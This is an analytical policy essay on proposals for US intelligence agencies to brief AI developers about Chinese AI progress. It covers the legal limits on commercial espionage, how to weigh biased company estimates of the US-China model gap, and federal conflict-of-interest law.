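The agencies already studied foreign economies for the government, so the argument was about who should benefit. *Economic Intelligence in the Post-Cold War Era*, a paper from the 1990s, quotes a CIA handbook that defines economic intelligence as information about foreign economic resources, activities and policies. A forecast of Russian oil production for the US Treasury would count, but stealing a French company's designs for an American competitor is a different activity. According to press reports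 that Cohen cites, French intelligence did spy on American companies, hiding microphones in the first-class seats of Air France jets to listen to executives.

In 1996 a nonpartisan commission asked for better economic intelligence but "strongly" endorsed the ban on secretly collecting foreign companies' proprietary information to help American ones. It said the agencies' role was "to provide support to the Government, not to the private sector". Some doubted that the Clinton administration was keeping to that role. In *Why spy?*, Kober accused it of diverting the agencies from serious threats such as terrorism to economic espionage. His worry about priorities applies to the current briefings too, since preparing them leaves analysts less time to work for the government.

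In 2014, President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 28 put in writing the rule that agencies could collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies. A year earlier, the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked documents that appeared to show the National Security Agency collecting intelligence on foreign businesses. President Biden repeated Obama's restriction in Executive Order 14086 in 2022. Under that order, as quoted by TechSpot, it is "not a legitimate objective" to collect such secrets to give American companies or "business sectors" a "competitive advantage".

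The written rule has two limits. Both documents deal with signals intelligence, mainly intercepted communications, so they do not directly cover what a human spy reports. They also restrict why an agency may collect a secret much more than what it may do with the secret afterwards. If the CIA gathered information on a Chinese laboratory to advise the President and later passed some of it to Google, its lawyers could argue that it had not collected the information to help Google.

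The wording also protects private commercial information, which would not include the Chinese government's AI strategy. The 2014 directive made exceptions for certain economic purposes, such as identifying sanctions violations or a foreign government's influence over a company. TechSpot notes that the CIA has spent decades tracking other countries' technological progress and their attempts to evade sanctions.

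The CIA could therefore have a reasonable legal case, depending on what it shares, but it declined to explain how the programme complies with the 2022 order. Cohen evidently thinks the rule still restricts agencies, because he wants the government to lift it formally. Agencies would have less need for a formal change if they could already do what he proposes by choosing their words carefully.

### Are the briefings a good idea?

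Cohen mainly argues that national security now depends on inventions by private companies. When the government developed most of the important military technology itself, it could use foreign secrets without sharing them with companies. In AI, the people who can use such secrets often work for companies such as Anthropic and Google. Cohen also points out that other countries never accepted the American rule against passing these secrets to companies. He cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which counted 224 cases of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology.

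Lawfare also disputes the claim that commercial spying breaks an international norm, because no country besides the United States has renounced it. China and the G20 countries made pledges against it in 2015 but have not renewed them. This is a good reason to doubt that American restraint will persuade China to stop, but it doesn't show that American agencies can share secrets with companies fairly.

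Supporters can also point to the Cold War, when the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defence contractors, who used them to design better aircraft and missiles. But the US government was buying those weapons, so the main benefit went to the armed forces. An AI developer may sell a better model to the Pentagon, but it will also sell the same model to banks, schools and its competitors' customers.

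Agencies also regularly brief companies on cyber threats, often without revealing their sources. The current official who spoke to the *Post* acknowledged that people could debate whether those briefings give companies an edge. A briefing that prevents a break-in certainly saves a company money, but it only protects what the company already has and doesn't show it how to improve its products. Cyber briefings are therefore a good precedent for telling developers what Chinese spies are trying to steal, but a poor one for telling them which research problems Chinese engineers cannot solve.

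Peter Chase, a former American diplomat at the German Marshall Fund, thinks Cohen's plan would create a risk of corruption, because officials would have something valuable to give to companies, and that choosing the recipients could become a mess. *CIA前高官直说了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, relays his comments from the *South China Morning Post*. He also fears for the protection of intellectual property, which depends on companies trusting governments with their secrets. He asks who would apply for a patent in a country known for stealing technology and handing it to other companies.

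Patents are a slightly odd example because governments publish them anyway. His point applies better to confidential data that foreign companies give to American regulators or store with American cloud providers. It also applies more to a programme that passes on stolen designs than to one that only describes general trends. Nobody outside the CIA programme can say publicly which kind it is closer to.

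Chase's worry about who receives the information is harder to dismiss. Suppose the five companies that officials named are the only ones in the programme, and they learn that a promising way of training models has failed in China. They can drop it, while a start-up with $30 million spends half its money finding out the same thing. The start-up's investors would see only that the large companies had made better decisions. Unlike a subsidy, this help never appears in a public budget, so the start-up would not know it had something to complain about.

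Officials could also withhold briefings from a company that had annoyed them. Anthropic is on the reported list despite its legal battle with the Pentagon, which is mildly reassuring. Cohen recognises the danger and wants rules to preserve competition and to stop anyone from using the intelligence for "partisan, political, or personal ambitions". According to 观察者网, he would limit the spying to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and share the results only with designated frontier technology sectors. Those limits would protect companies in allied countries, but they would not determine which companies within a sector get a briefing.

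Responding to the *Post* story, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused US intelligence agencies of treating competition as a security issue and stealing trade secrets. She said countries should keep AI development open and not seek "absolute advantage and technological monopoly", according to Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry had made a more specific threat in September. In 商务部's *中方正告美方* (2026), the ministry cited the American orders of 2014 and 2022 in its case against Washington and promised necessary measures under Chinese law, including the Counter-Espionage Law.

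Legal retaliation by China seems more likely than more spying, which is not a very convincing threat because China already spies on American companies. Chinese police could question an American company's staff in Shanghai, for instance, and officials could tell Chinese firms to stop dealing with it. China has also proposed new restrictions on exports of 14 technologies, including some in AI, although published accounts do not link the restrictions to the CIA's activities.

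Europe's reaction could matter more to the developers' business. Biden issued the 2022 order largely to persuade the European Union to let companies keep sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. If Washington interprets the order's limits loosely, European courts will have a new reason to object to those transfers. A bank in Frankfurt might also hesitate to give its documents to an AI company that regularly meets with the CIA, even if the company only listens.

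### Telling a warning from an advantage

Before each briefing, officials could ask who will hear it, what it covers, how detailed it is, and whether the recipients' competitors will get the same briefing. Asking these questions gives clear answers in two hypothetical cases.

In the first, the CIA learns that Chinese intelligence officers are posing as recruiters to approach people who maintain data centres for AI companies. In the second, an agent in a Chinese laboratory reports that its researchers spent eight months on a cheaper training method, which stopped working on large models, and have just found a way to fix it.

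| | False recruiters | Cheaper training method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who hears it | Heads of security at every company that stores a frontier model | Research directors at two developers |
| Subject | A threat to the companies in the room | A foreign laboratory's research |
| Detail | The recruiters' cover names and the jobs they target | The method, the point at which it failed and the fix |
| What competitors get | The same warning, with a tear-line version for smaller firms within two days | Nothing |

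The briefing on recruiters is clearly a warning. The companies can block the recruiters' approaches, and the details would be of little use for anything else. Firms that employ more people in data centres will gain more, but the government has not favoured them.

The briefing on the training method is clearly an advantage, because it could save the two developers months of work that everyone else would still have to do. Inviting every American developer would be fairer to the start-up, but it would not make the collection legitimate if the agency collected the secret to help the entire American AI industry beat its Chinese competitors. The 2022 order mentions "business sectors" as well as companies, so that purpose is not permitted either.

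The government could still use what the agent reported. If the cheaper method lets China train strong models with fewer chips, officials may need to reconsider export controls, which they can do without giving the method to an American company. They could later publish a general statement that Chinese laboratories are becoming more efficient. A tear line normally hides sources, but here it should also hide the training method.

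Harder cases lie between these two, and the reported CIA briefings may be among them. Suppose officials tell a company that Chinese laboratories are having trouble with their home-made chips. That is close to what an attentive reader could learn from the press. If they add that one laboratory's chips fail when it links more than 20,000 of them, and describe the networking software fault responsible, they could help an engineer who is building a similar system. Both briefings describe where China is struggling, so officials can't judge whether a briefing is acceptable by its subject alone. They also have to consider how detailed it is and what work the listener does.

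A person's job matters because people can't choose to forget a briefing. A research director who hears that a method fails will be less inclined to fund it, even after sincerely promising not to use the information. The company's records will show only that the director chose another project. Agencies would therefore do better to brief security staff on threats and keep foreign research secrets away from people who plan products. In a small company, the same person may handle both security and product planning.

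This separation would be harder in a fusion centre than in a series of briefings. An officer can remove the commercial details before a briefing, but a centre's company staff would work on the raw evidence. If they helped to judge whether the Chinese training method works, they would learn what it is. Government analysts could keep the report to themselves and ask a hypothetical question instead, such as whether a certain change would make training cheaper, but a good engineer would wonder why they were asking.

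A centre could give company staff full access to evidence about theft and misuse, but restrict secret reports on foreign laboratories' methods to government analysts and independent experts. That would make its estimates of China's progress somewhat worse, because many of the people who best understand the newest training methods work for frontier developers. The centre could still ask them to explain published research and their own companies' experience, as long as the questions did not reveal what the secret reports contained.

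## How a company's interest can bend an assessment

Company staff can influence an estimate of China's progress even if they never read a secret report. They know which tests make a model look strong, and they decide which incidents to tell the centre about. Few will lie, but people find evidence more convincing when they want its conclusion to be true. A developer's staff may want officials to believe that China is close behind, far behind, or close only because it copied their company.

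Suppose officials ask a fusion centre how many months Chinese laboratories are behind the US frontier. Published estimates from 2026 range from about two months to twelve. Self-interest explains some of that range, but much of it comes from people measuring different things.

### What the tests measure

CAISI publishes the most detailed tests of Chinese models. America's AI Action Plan requires the government to evaluate foreign AI systems, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then, about eight months behind the frontier.

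The method comes from the statistics of exams. Each model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it, and one extra unit of ability raises that to 73 per cent. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means roughly ten times better odds. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times better odds of solving a given task. CAISI estimated the gap in months by matching DeepSeek V4 with an older American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

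The result depends heavily on which tests are used. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was only about two months behind. CAISI committed to a list of tests in advance and included two that are not public, which makes its figure more trustworthy. But it gave mathematics the same weight as cyber operations, and a different, equally sensible weighting would give a different number of months.

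The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported the May result as a sign that Chinese models were losing ground. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a newer Chinese model matched GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In cyber operations, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cyber abilities with its own tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks, and nearly seven months behind on "ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a Chinese model from October had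 matched an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges.

A developer's own results tend to be more flattering than those of outside testers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests in the benchmarks Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described an exercise in which models had to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. Both sets of results can be accurate, because Moonshot and the two institutes tested different things.

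People who agree on which tests to use can still disagree about how many months one group of models trails another. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. It also found that the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. The four-month figure measures the time since an American model first reached the same score, while the seven-month figure estimates how long a follower would need to catch up at the usual pace. The first method gives a smaller gap when the frontier has just advanced quickly, so a company that wanted to report a short gap or a long one could find an honest method for either.

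The measured gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the date of the comparison. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a public index on 3 December and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score an American model had reached 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

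| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's own tests, spring 2026 | About 2 months | DeepSeek V4 on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 on nine tests in five fields |
| CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months; 4 in cyber | GLM-5.2 on software, science, mathematics and cyber tests |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Open-weight models, cyber only |
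| AISI, December 2026 | About 4 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro on three cyber ranges |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days | The best open-weight model on a public index |

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the gap at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimates three to 12 months, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's account of its report. That range is probably right, but it is too wide to help an official make a decision.

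Some people give the gap between US and Chinese AI models as a percentage, which makes it look very small. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cited a figure of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported around 3 per cent in October, "the lowest on record". China Daily is a state newspaper and has an interest in reporting a small gap. A difference of 3 per cent between test scores may take a week or a year to close, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

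### Chips, copying and secret sources

A fusion centre would have evidence that benchmarks leave out, such as chip counts, which show roughly how much computing power a country has for training and running models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts US AI computing power at about nine times China's and argues that this lead matters more than a few months of research. A large advantage in chips can evidently coexist with a small gap in test scores, so chip counts are more useful than test scores for judging where the two countries are heading.

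Estimates of how many chips Chinese companies have also come from people with a stake in the answer. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the Pentagon contractor Scale AI, said on television that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US rules barred from China. DeepSeek had written that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The two statements could both be true, because a company can own far more chips than it uses for one training run. Two months before Wang spoke, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel had posted a similar figure for DeepSeek's chips, but his figure covered several types. Wang may have had his own source, or he may have been repeating Patel's figure and got the type of chip slightly wrong.

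Secret collection might reveal what Chinese laboratories have not released, which no public test can do. But an agent inside a laboratory may exaggerate to seem valuable, or may overhear a manager who is exaggerating to investors.

Evidence of distillation changes what a test score means. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from China's own chips, researchers and data, and ones derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese laboratories would have to slow down as well if they are mostly copying, but could overtake the American companies if their progress is homegrown.

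American developers made their main allegations early in 2026. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders could not check this, because Anthropic did not publish the logs. By Anthropic's own count, DeepSeek was responsible for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, or less than 1 per cent.

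Officials then repeated the charge in the April memorandum by President Trump's science adviser and the September advisory by the NSA, the FBI and CISA. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. It also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, so it does not attribute that progress to theft alone.

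DeepSeek has denied part of this, telling the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper that its R1 model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, although its training data came from the web and would have included some text written by other AI models. *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), an anonymous post on insufferable.dev, argues that Anthropic benefits from such accusations because they make it easier to introduce legal restrictions on Chinese models. The post also argues that the days of "mindless distilling" are over and that Western laboratories now borrow methods that DeepSeek publishes, such as ways of using much less memory in long conversations.

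Anthropic's motive is a reason to check its logs, but it does not make them false. The evidence that some Chinese companies distilled American models is fairly strong, because Anthropic described specific accounts and methods, and government agencies later made the same accusation. It is much less clear how many months the companies gained by copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse in the cyber tests than in other tests. That would make sense if American models refuse most requests for attack code, since the copier would then have few good answers to learn from. But a laboratory that had put less effort into training its model to hack could get the same results.

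### Who gains from which answer

A short gap between American and Chinese AI helps developers who want officials to leave their release dates alone. Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly made that argument to the President in May. It also helps contractors, because a close race is a reason to spend more on defence. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an article in the national security publication *The Cipher Brief*, used a gap of "only 7-10 months" to argue that the government should help AI companies with their security. A long gap helps an American developer persuade investors that Chinese competitors will not soon undercut it.

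Investors closely follow estimates of the AI gap between the US and China. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, which writes research for investors, put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. Someone who owns shares in a Chinese developer gains if people believe that figure, while someone about to buy those shares may prefer that people don't believe it.

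Both a short gap and a long gap can be used to argue for or against export controls. A supporter can say that a short gap makes it urgent to close loopholes, or that a long gap proves the controls work. An opponent can say that a short gap proves the controls have failed, or that a long gap makes it safe to sell more chips. The dispute is therefore often more about what explains the gap than about its size.

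Anthropic supports the controls. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and that this made the controls more important. The company later argued that distillation strengthened the case for them, because large-scale copying also needs chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposes strict controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025. That November he told the *Financial Times* that China would win the AI race. Within hours he softened this, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America".

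The two companies have also argued about smuggling. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in a false pregnancy bump and packed others with live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". Customs officers had caught smugglers using both methods, but reportedly with ordinary processors and graphics cards. The anecdotes were therefore true but provided almost no evidence of how many advanced AI chips were reaching China. An analyst who checked only the accuracy of each company's statements would miss this kind of distortion.

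### Three reports that may be one

Suppose the centre's analysts initially put the chance that the gap is under six months at 25 per cent. Three companies then report that it is. Each report is three times as likely if the gap is that short as if it isn't. The numbers here are invented.

In 1,000 hypothetical situations like this one, the gap is under six months in 250 and longer in 750. If a company reports a short gap in 60 per cent of the situations where the gap is short and 20 per cent of those where it is longer, the ratio between the two rates is three.

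If the companies work independently, all three report a short gap in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 of the 250 situations where the gap is short, which is 54. All three mistakenly report one in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the other 750, which is 6. So when all three report a short gap, the gap is short in 54 of 60 situations, a probability of 90 per cent.

Suppose all three companies got their information from the same consultant. When the consultant says the gap is short, all three say so. This happens in 60 per cent of the 250 situations and 20 per cent of the 750, or 150 of each, so the probability that the gap is short is 50 per cent. The second and third reports add no evidence, even if they are worded differently.

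Finally, suppose the consultant's clients like to hear that China is close. The consultant still reports a short gap in 60 per cent of the situations where the gap is short, but also in 40 per cent of those where it is not. The ratio falls to 1.5. There are still 150 correct reports, but 300 false ones, so the probability that a report of a short gap is correct is only 33 per cent.

| What lies behind the three reports | Gap really is short | Gap is longer | Probability of a short gap |
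| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three independent sources | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| One shared source | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| One shared source with an interest | 150 | 300 | 33% |

Analysts can do the sum more quickly with odds. A probability of 25 per cent means odds of 1 to 3, and analysts multiply the odds by the ratio once for each independent source. Three sources give 27 to 3, or 90 per cent. One source gives 3 to 3, or 50 per cent, and one interested source gives 1.5 to 3, or about 33 per cent. If only two of the three companies had shared a source, the odds would be 9 to 3, or 75 per cent. Three separate sources that all had an interest would give about 53 per cent, so adding companies with the same bias raises confidence slowly.

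A company's interest can also make its report more credible, if the report goes against that interest. If a developer that has been lobbying against delays tells the centre that China is further behind than people think, wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the claim, because it weakens the developer's own case.

The hard part in practice is tracing each estimate to its source. *The Cipher Brief* credited its estimate of seven to ten months to "experts", a few months after Amodei had published the same range. The experts may have reached it independently, but a reader cannot tell. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag of open models at four to eight months "according to external data". Treating that figure and the external data as two estimates would count one estimate twice, even though a government institute published the figure.

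The distillation allegations have the same problem. By November, two developers, a White House adviser, three agencies and a congressional committee had made similar claims. If the officials relied mainly on the developers' logs, the claims rest on one or two sources. If the NSA also intercepted messages between Chinese engineers discussing the accounts, there is at least one more. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case, but a centre's analysts could if they had access to both the logs and any intercepts.

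Analysts cannot calculate the true ratio for a company. They would have to estimate it from the company's record, so a new centre would be guessing at first. Even a guess is useful, because to make one, analysts must state how much less they trust a source with a stake in the assessment.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 had shown that Soviet rockets were powerful. In 1958 the US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 of these missiles in the early 1960s.

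The Air Force, which wanted money for bombers and missiles, generally gave the highest estimates. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, gave lower ones. At least one company was also involved. Convair built the Atlas missile for the Air Force, and Thomas Lanphier, one of its vice presidents, had once worked for Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force. In August 1958 the two men told the director of the CIA that the agency was underestimating the Soviet programme. Symington then repeated the claim in public, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

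American satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union in August 1960. In June 1961 the joint estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. By September, with better pictures, it had fallen to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force still estimated about 50. The real number was probably a handful, and the missile gap was in the United States' favour.

Interest was only one cause of the mistake. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, boasted about missiles he did not have, and analysts had seen very little of the country before the satellites. With so little evidence, each service could fill the gaps with assumptions that suited it. Analysts today know similarly little about unreleased Chinese models, the most secret part of the AI question. This uncertainty may be harder to resolve, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not what a model inside it can do.

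### What analytic standards catch

US intelligence agencies write their assessments under Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose present form dates from 2015. The directive requires analysts to be objective and independent of political considerations. They must also describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and say when a judgement has changed. A fusion centre inside the intelligence community would have to follow the directive. A centre elsewhere could adopt it, but company staff would need training to use it.

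The directive gives fixed meanings to words of probability. Something "very likely" has a chance of 80 to 95 per cent, "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent, and "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent. In the invented example, the same three company reports would make a short gap very likely, about as likely as not, or unlikely, depending on what the analysts knew about the reports' origin. The fixed meanings stop a writer from using "may" to avoid committing to a probability, but they do not show whether that probability is well founded.

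Source descriptions deal with interest most directly, because the directive lists motivation and possible bias among what analysts should describe. "An American developer reports" is a poor description. A better one would add that the developer supports export controls, that its own logs are the only evidence, and that no agency has checked them. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 does part of this in public. It quotes Z.ai's claim that the model is somewhere between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, then adds that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. But analysts can only describe interests they know about, so they would leave out a company adviser's undisclosed shares in a chip maker.

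Analysts also state how confident they are in an estimate, separately from how likely something is. They might put the chance of a short gap at 60 per cent and have high confidence in that figure because several good tests support it, or low confidence because it comes from one engineer's remark. If the analysts had traced the three reports to one consultant, they would state lower confidence. Otherwise, the agreement between companies would make them more confident than they should be.

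Rival teams work on the same question separately. CAISI and AISI did this by chance with GLM-5.2 in July. They used different cyber tasks, and both found the model level with Opus 4.6 on their main measures, though it trailed on AISI's ranges. Their agreement is much stronger evidence than two companies quoting the same benchmark. When the institutes later tested Kimi K3 together, they could check each other's work, but they produced only one assessment, based on few tests.

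A rival team can also be biased. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of the Soviet Union. The agency chose people who already thought it was too relaxed, and several of their more alarming claims turned out to be wrong. An AI centre that drew its rival team only from developers would have the same problem.

Dissenting notes let an agency record its disagreement in the report. During the missile gap, they showed that the armed services disagreed, so an attentive reader could ask why the highest estimate came from the service that wanted the most missiles. But readers often pay little attention to dissent. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau correctly disagreed with the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the war went ahead. In a fusion centre, companies might also use dissenting notes as advertising.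 It would be safer to let companies dissent only on technical facts and require them to show their evidence.

The directive's last safeguard is an ombudsman at ODNI, who hears complaints from analysts that someone has distorted their work. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported that analysts working on Russia and analysts working on China had applied different standards to foreign interference in the 2020 election. An AI centre could easily have a similar problem if one team counted months from a model's release and another used a trend line. But Zulauf's report came two months after the vote. An ombudsman also depends on complaints, and no one complains about a bias that everyone shares, while a secondee who hopes to return to a good job at a developer has a reason to keep quiet.

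These safeguards do not cover how an assessment is used after publication. When the Kimi K3 results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as proof of American leadership, as a post on Damus (2026) pointed out. The institutes had called the assessment preliminary.

### Who makes the final judgement

The simplest protection is to keep company staff out of the final judgement. They could supply and explain evidence, but government analysts would choose the probability, the confidence level and the wording. This would stop a developer from bargaining a gap of eight months down to six in the last meeting, but the developer could still choose which logs to hand over at the start, and the government analysts could still be biased.

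The main objection is again that accuracy would suffer, because developers' staff often know best how to test a frontier model, and small technical choices can change a result. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. To measure the American models' full abilities, CAISI used versions with some of the usual safeguards switched off. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

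The objection is a good one, but it mostly concerns the evidence. Z.ai improved CAISI's test by providing a prompt, but that was no reason for it to help decide how far behind China is. An American developer's engineers can likewise tell the centre that a test ran with too little computing time or that a score is implausibly high. Analysts can usually check such advice by rerunning the test.

Some advice cannot be checked this way. Suppose an engineer says that a Chinese laboratory's new training method will probably fail on large models. The forecast rests on years of experience, and an analyst without that experience can neither confirm it nor safely ignore it. The centre could ask engineers at several developers separately, before they talk to each other, and also ask a university researcher and someone who has recently left the industry. The law on conflicts of interest would limit some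 of these choices. The analysts could give the forecast considerable weight if the engineers and the outsiders agreed, but should give it less if only the engineers believed it and only their companies stood to gain from it.

Companies could also read the technical parts of a draft and submit written corrections. The analysts would keep the comments and record which ones they accepted. If a draft gave a gap of six to eight months and the final report gave four to six, an inspector could see whether the analysts had changed it because of new test results or only because a company objected.

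Under these rules, a centre using the evidence public in December 2026 might write that the best released Chinese models are probably three to eight months behind, depending on the task. It could have moderate confidence in this estimate because separate groups using different tests reached similar figures. For unreleased models, it would have to report low confidence and explain that much of its information came from developers with a commercial stake in the answer. Officials would probably find this less satisfying than a single number, but if a developer then told them that the gap was definitely under three months, they would know to ask which models it was comparing, and how.

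## Rules on people and companies with a stake in the answer

Analytic standards are meant to limit how much an interest affects an assessment, whereas American ethics law is mostly meant to keep people with an interest away from the work. Because Congress wrote that law with contracts, licences and legal claims in mind, it is very strict about an intelligence centre's report on one named company but may not apply at all to a report on China.

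### The criminal law

The main rule is section 208 of the federal criminal code, which dates from 1962. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), makes it a crime for officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The interests of a spouse, minor child or business partner count as the official's own, as do those of any organisation the official works for or is negotiating with about a job.

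The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years if the official broke the law wilfully. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from a group that collects federal enforcement data, lists two in fiscal year 2026. The law probably prevents conflicts mainly through ethics officers, who tell people in advance what to stay out of.

18 U.S.C. 208 applies only to a "particular matter". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines this as a matter focused on specific people or companies, or on a small and identifiable group of them. The definition covers a rule that applies only to meat-packing plants, but not a safety rule for every employer in the country. The matter must also have a "direct and predictable" effect on the official's interest, which means a close causal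 link and a real possibility of gain or loss of any size.

An assessment of whether one developer's model can break into power grids would normally qualify if officials will use the assessment to decide what happens to that model. Advice on which chips Nvidia may sell abroad would qualify too. A general estimate of China's progress probably would not, because it does not focus on any company's interests. An analyst with $2 million of Nvidia shares might therefore be free to help write that estimate, although Nvidia has a large stake in the answer.

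That could change if the government ties export controls to the estimate, as Rosen and Covino propose. The estimate would then be much more closely linked to Nvidia's sales, and a cautious ethics officer would keep the shareholder from working on it. The regulation has no example involving intelligence work, so the officer would have to reason by analogy from its examples about meat packers and drug companies.

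A milder rule on impartiality covers some of what section 208 misses. Under this rule, officials should stay out of certain matters if a reasonable person would question their fairness, for example because a recent employer is involved. The rule is not a criminal law, and the agency can let an official take part if it decides that its need for their work outweighs the concern about fairness.

### Four people at the same meeting

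The rules treat people differently even if they sit at the same table and read the same evidence.

| Person | Who pays | Does section 208 apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal employee | The government | Yes |
| Special government employee | The government, or nobody | Yes, with extra exceptions for members of advisory committees |
| Secondee under the intelligence exchange | The company | Yes, and the company's interests count as the secondee's own |
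| Company representative on a board | The company | No |

A special government employee is a temporary or part-time expert who works for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. A virology professor who comes in two days a week would qualify.

Congress gave the intelligence agencies their own secondment scheme in 2019. The U.S. Code's *Intelligence Community Public-private Talent Exchange* lets a company lend an employee to an agency for between three months and two years, renewable up to five years. The company keeps paying the employee's salary and may not charge it directly to a federal contract. The secondee counts as a federal employee under the main ethics laws, and may do work reserved for government only if the agency's head requests it in writing. A centre would probably need such a request for any secondee who helps write its judgements.

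Either side can end the secondment at any time and for any reason, so a company that disliked the direction of an assessment could recall its engineer.

In 2022, the intelligence community's public-private talent exchange was sending intelligence officers to companies but had not finished its procedures for hosting company staff, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Public-Private Talent Exchange Pilot* (2022). Congress then added AI to the fields the exchange must focus on and asked for three annual reports on how agencies use the exchange, according to AGORA's *Enhancement of authority for intelligence community public-private talent exchanges*. Other federal exchanges have different rules, and the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) includes a table showing which ethics laws apply to each.

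Section 208 does not apply to company representatives on federal advisory committees, because representatives are understood to speak for an organisation or an industry. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that some agencies had wrongly labelled experts as representatives when they wanted the experts' own judgement. Those experts did not go through the usual review of their finances.

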